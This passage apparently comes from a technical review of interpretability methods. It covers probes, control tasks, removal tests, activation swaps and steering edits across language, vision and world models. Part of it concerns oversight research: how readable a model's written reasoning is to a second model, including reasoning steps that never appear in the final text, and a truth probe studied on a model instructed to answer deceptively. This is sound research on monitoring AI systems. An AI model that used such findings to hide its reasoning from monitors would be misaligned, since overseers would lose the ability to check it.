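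The vectors are readable because each one is a weighted average of word embeddings, so a list of likely words describes it well. This does not depend on separate ideas occupying separate regions. Engels and colleagues warn that models with a different design or more training by trial and error might lose this readability, and they call their argument for interpretability "not airtight".

In tests, a second model inferred facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its written reasoning about as well as it did for Gemma 4. Most of this reasoning spanned several canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, so the result may not hold for reasoning within a single canvas.

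Within a canvas, the final text can omit a step that the model seems to need. In one task, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, filled in the later terms, and then replaced the 3, which was therefore readable only in the intermediate steps. Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms, but they inferred this from the order in which the tokens appeared and did not test whether removing the 3 would change those terms.

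## Tests of what the model uses

A latent vector can contain a feature that the rest of the network ignores. For example, a decoder might receive the ideal code (a, b) for smiles and glasses, with 1 for present and −1 for absent, but use only a and draw every face without glasses. A probe would still recover b perfectly, and the code would get the maximum MIG and DCI scores, but changing b from −1 to 1 would have no effect on the image.

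*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) describes a transformer that summarises the light from a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice as a vector of 256 numbers. A small output network computes the neutrino's direction from this vector alone. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify a feature that was active for bright events with little noise. Removing it raised the average direction error by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features (0.024 degrees). Replacing the whole vector with its average changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees.

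They then trained a second head on the same vectors to predict the size of the first head's error. Removing the same feature raised the predicted error by just over a third. Both tests used the same latent space, so its geometry could not have shown which head depended on the feature.

### Random labels as a check on probes

A probe can also be accurate because of what the probe itself has learned. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For a control task, they gave each word the same random tag wherever it occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

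| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the large one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

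*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that random tags make an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed tag in the control, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74 per cent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

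Even an ideal control task would not reveal that the toy network's decoder ignores b. The latent vector has only two numbers, too few for a linear probe to memorise random labels for a large set of photographs, so the probe for b would be highly selective.

### Removing a decodable direction

If a model relies on a feature, removing that feature should harm the model's performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on the final layer of BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions the classifier used from BERT's vectors. They repeated this until no new classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how often BERT predicted the right word, and compared this with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Before any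 removal, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

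Part of speech clearly matters for BERT's predictions. The start of a phrase can be decoded with accuracy well above the 59 per cent expected from guessing, but removing that information did not make the predictions worse. For grammatical relations, the random control reduced prediction accuracy almost as much as the real removal. Both procedures removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, so the low accuracy afterwards is little evidence of whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

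These phrase figures are for words that BERT could see in its input. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about the end of a phrase lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Repeated removal can destroy more than its target. In the earlier code, z₁ = a + b and z₂ = b, and the probe for the smile computes z₁ − z₂. Removing that direction leaves only z₁ + z₂ = a + 2b. A threshold on this number still identifies the smile 75 per cent of the time, so a procedure that continues until no linear classifier beats chance must remove this direction too, which erases the information about glasses along with the smile. However, the average vectors for smiling and unsmiling faces differ only in z₁, so removing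 that one direction eliminates the smile and leaves b untouched. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends this kind of projection, or LEACE, because both are more targeted than the original procedure.

Removing a feature can also fail to show that the model uses it. A later layer may recover the feature from nonlinear traces that linear removal leaves behind, or a normally inactive component may compensate. Removal tests therefore need to compare any drop in performance with the effect of random removal and, if there is no drop, check that the information is gone.

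### Swapping activations between inputs

An experimenter can also replace activations with the corresponding ones from another input instead of deleting information. Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer trained to count black rectangles. The network has 12 layers and represents each image patch with a vector called a token. An extra CLS token collects information for the final answer.

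One image contained objects A and B, and another contained only A. In the middle layers, the researchers replaced A's token in the one-object image with A's token from the two-object image. The network's answer changed from one to two, although both tokens represented the same object. The reverse swap changed the answer from two to one. Linear probes recovered the count poorly from object tokens in these layers. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping object tokens no longer changed the answer.

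Probes recovered the count from the CLS token with more than 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The architecture explains some of these results. The network computes its answer from the CLS token, so an object token at the end of the network cannot affect the output, like b in the toy network. A CLS token swapped in the middle layers can affect the output, but later layers can overwrite it with new information from the objects, which is Huang and Chang's tentative explanation for the failed swap. The failure therefore does not show that the count stored there is unused.

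Whether the count is "weakly decodable" also depends on the probe. Each probe was linear, used one randomly chosen object token per image, and was trained on 750 images, fewer than the 768 numbers in each vector. A nonlinear probe, or one that combined several tokens, might have recovered the count earlier. The swaps did not always transfer an exact count. In one test, a token from a three-object image raised the answer from one to two but never to three. The experiment covers one trained network and 20 pairs of images, but it establishes that a poor probe result is not a reason to skip the swap.

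### Edits that create their own effect

Swapping a whole token transfers everything the token contains. To isolate one feature, researchers swap only the component along a chosen direction. This narrower swap can produce an effect that the network never produces by itself.

We can add a third coordinate c to the toy network. It is 0 for every real face, but the decoder would draw glasses if it were positive. We then take the direction v = (0, 1, 1)/√2 and replace the component along it in a face without glasses, (a, −1, 0), with the component from a face with glasses, (a, 1, 0). The two vectors differ by √2 along v, so the swap adds (0, 1, 1) and gives (a, 0, 1), for which the decoder draws glasses. If we instead copy over both b and c, we get (a, 1, 0), and the picture doesn't change. The direction v correlates with glasses because it includes b, which the decoder ignores. Swapping along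 v changes the picture because it makes c positive, which never happens for a real face. An experimenter who tried only the first swap could wrongly conclude that v is where the network keeps its information about glasses.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found such a direction in a language model completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping activations best produces the desired output. Swapping activations along this direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. Swapping the layer's entire activation changed it by only 8 per cent.

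The layer may really represent the feature twice, with effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their argument predicts such a pair in every layer of this type that lies between two components exchanging the feature. Wu and colleagues have replied that the effects can still be meaningful. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the complete swap does not settle the question either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated by other means also had a larger effect than the complete swap at its location.

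Adding a direction carries the same risk. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small network that assigns an input to class A when its hidden units sum to more than zero. They added the average difference between the two classes to a class B vector, which turned (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now chose class A, as if the edit had supplied the missing feature. But the only active hidden unit computes

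max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is 0.5 for the edited vector and 0 for every real input of either class. For the other class B input in the example, the same edit worked through a unit that real class A inputs also activate, so one direction can succeed for a good reason and a bad one.

Edits often push activations outside the range the model normally produces. If real vectors fill a disc of radius 1, swapping one coordinate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) can produce (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues measured such departures in real models after mean-difference edits, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and alignment search. These departures are harmless if the directions in which the edited vector is unusual have no effect on later layers.

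Telling harmless from harmful cases is difficult because nobody knows the true mechanism of a large model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models. The planted units stayed at zero on every test prompt, so they did not affect normal behaviour. Switching them off showed which edits depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", alignment search relied heavily on the easily visible kinds of pathway. In 81 to 100 per cent of its successes, the planted units supplied more than half of the margin for the chosen answer.

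The distance between an edited vector and its nearest natural neighbour did not identify the edits whose success depended on a planted pathway. It scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these misleading edits tended to lie closer to natural vectors than the sound ones did. A better test held the later units within the ranges they reach in normal runs and measured how much of the effect disappeared. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 for the easily visible pathways but was unreliable when every unit stayed within its normal range and only their combination was unnatural.

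In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one grammar task when the researchers prevented the search from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. Hidden pathways may be rare in ordinary edits but common when an optimiser searches for any direction that works.

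A successful edit shows that the model can respond to changes along a direction. To claim that the model relies on that direction, a researcher also has to show that values along it vary across natural inputs, that this natural variation changes the output, and that the edit's effect passes through computations that also occur in unedited runs.

### Separating the probe's features from the model's

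In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was told to answer deceptively, and each answer was "True" or "False". A sparse autoencoder split the activations of one layer into 16,384 features. The researchers ranked these by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the answer. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about two.

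Removing features near the top of both rankings changed up to 27 per cent of the answers, a figure reached with 54 shared features. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The next table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs.

| How the researchers chose the features | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
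|---|---|---|
| Probe direction combined with activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's score three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. One reason is that a feature can point close to the probe's direction but rarely be active.

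The shared features had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18 per cent of the answers, so the experiment does not show that the direction was irrelevant. Almost all the changes were from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one test), and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the edit biased the answers towards "False" without making them more honest.

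Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which features in two smaller language models contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token, and found a sharper division. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and left every next token unchanged. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and lowered the probe's score by 0.7. The division was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25 per cent of cases. The test covers a single token, so it could miss a representation of toxicity that matters only later in the text.

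### Conditions for a direction to have an effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why adding a concept's direction works in one sentence and fails in another. Let v be the direction, and let J be the matrix that gives the change in each token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, for a small change in the activations. Let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. For a small step along v, the total probability of the concept's tokens changes at a rate of

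σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the direction affects the output at all. Responsiveness, the second, is low when the concept's tokens are very improbable or already almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the change favours those tokens over others.

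Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to each of "green" and "blue", and a unit step along v raises the logit of "green" by 2. The capacity is 1, the responsiveness 0.5 and the alignment 1, so the probability of "green" rises at a rate of 0.5. If "green" starts at a probability of 0.01, the capacity falls to about 0.2 and the responsiveness to 0.1, so the rate is only 0.02. If v raises both logits equally, the capacity is zero. If v raises only the logit of "blue", the alignment is −1 and the edit lowers the probability of "green", which it was meant to raise.

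Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They added each concept's direction in 16,000 passages of text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Relative to cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent, while low alignment could reverse it. The formula guarantees this pattern for tiny steps, and it also held in the experiment for edits of practical size.

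Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the available dimensions. The most effective direction for a given concept varied from one passage to another. When transferred to a different passage, it kept at most 40 per cent of its alignment, and less than 10 per cent in early layers. If image models behaved similarly, a single "smile direction" for all faces would be unusual.

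A direction can meet all of these conditions for having an effect even if the model never uses it. In the extended toy network, a small increase in c could strongly affect whether the decoder draws glasses, even though c is 0 for every real face. The decoder ignores b, so b has a capacity of zero.

### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

Huang and Chang's results come from a vision transformer, and the truth probes, removal tests and three conditions come from language models. The same tests can be applied to variational autoencoders and diffusion models, but the numerical results do not carry over.

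The KL term discourages an ordinary variational autoencoder from storing features that its decoder ignores, such as b in the toy network. Attaching a label classifier to the latent vector removes this protection, because the classifier rewards storing b whether or not the decoder uses it. The clusters for reasoning rules arose under that kind of reward.

Bach and colleagues swapped style codes, and Haas and colleagues swapped h-space activations. These swaps moved whole blocks of the latent representation, so they show that a block matters but not which direction within it matters.

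In a closer equivalent for a variational autoencoder, the experimenter would encode two faces, one with glasses and one without, and swap only their components along the direction a probe had found. The experimenter would then compare the decoded picture with those produced by swapping along a random direction and by swapping the whole encoding, and check whether the edited vector resembled real encodings. The proposed exchange of cluster centres in the reasoning model needs the same check because it adds a mean difference, as in Grant and colleagues' example. In a diffusion model, an edit at one denoising step changes the input to every later step, so unnatural activations could accumulate.

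Yang Liu and Yuming Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, applied a demanding version of the test to a recurrent network rather than a variational autoencoder or diffusion model. The network predicts the motion of two colliding discs from an internal state of 192 numbers. Liu and Chen changed this state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, to represent a new velocity for one disc. The network then predicted the next 12 steps without further input. A successful edit had to reproduce the trajectory that a simulator computed for the new velocity, preserve quantities that the new velocity should not affect, and do better than random and wrongly targeted edits.

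Velocity edits passed and met the replication rule, which required success on two of three newly trained networks. Position edits failed the specificity checks. Even for velocity, the effect quickly spread through the rest of the state, so Liu and Chen describe the four dimensions as an entry point for edits rather than where the network stores physical information.

### Geometry as a guide to what to test

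Experimenters can't test every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they need a way to choose candidates. Directions derived from labelled examples are better candidates than random ones. In Shafran and Geva's models, the difference between the average vectors for texts with and without a concept had 90 per cent more capacity than a random direction, and the weights of a linear probe had 38 per cent more.

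Combining a probe with information about the later layers works better still. Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to the subspace with the highest capacity, which improved a score for steering text towards a concept by 17 to 118 per cent across the four models, while the probes' accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues' most effective set of 16 features was selected using the probe's direction and the features' activity, without information about the model's answers.

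*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that probes can predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when swapped in. Swaps from some positions in the reasoning succeed more often than swaps from others, so the control probes used labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

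*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from training by comparing probe directions with the directions to which a language model's training loss was most sensitive. After the first few dozen training steps, probe directions for real concepts matched these loss-sensitive directions more closely than probe directions for random labels did in about 90 per cent of measurements on the larger of the two models.

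A search limited to recognisable features can miss what a model is most sensitive to. The direction head in the neutrino model was most sensitive to an axis that hardly overlapped with any validated feature (cosine similarity at most 0.15). Moving the vector along the directions the head was most sensitive to changed the neutrino's predicted direction, but the researchers could not match the axis to any named physical quantity.
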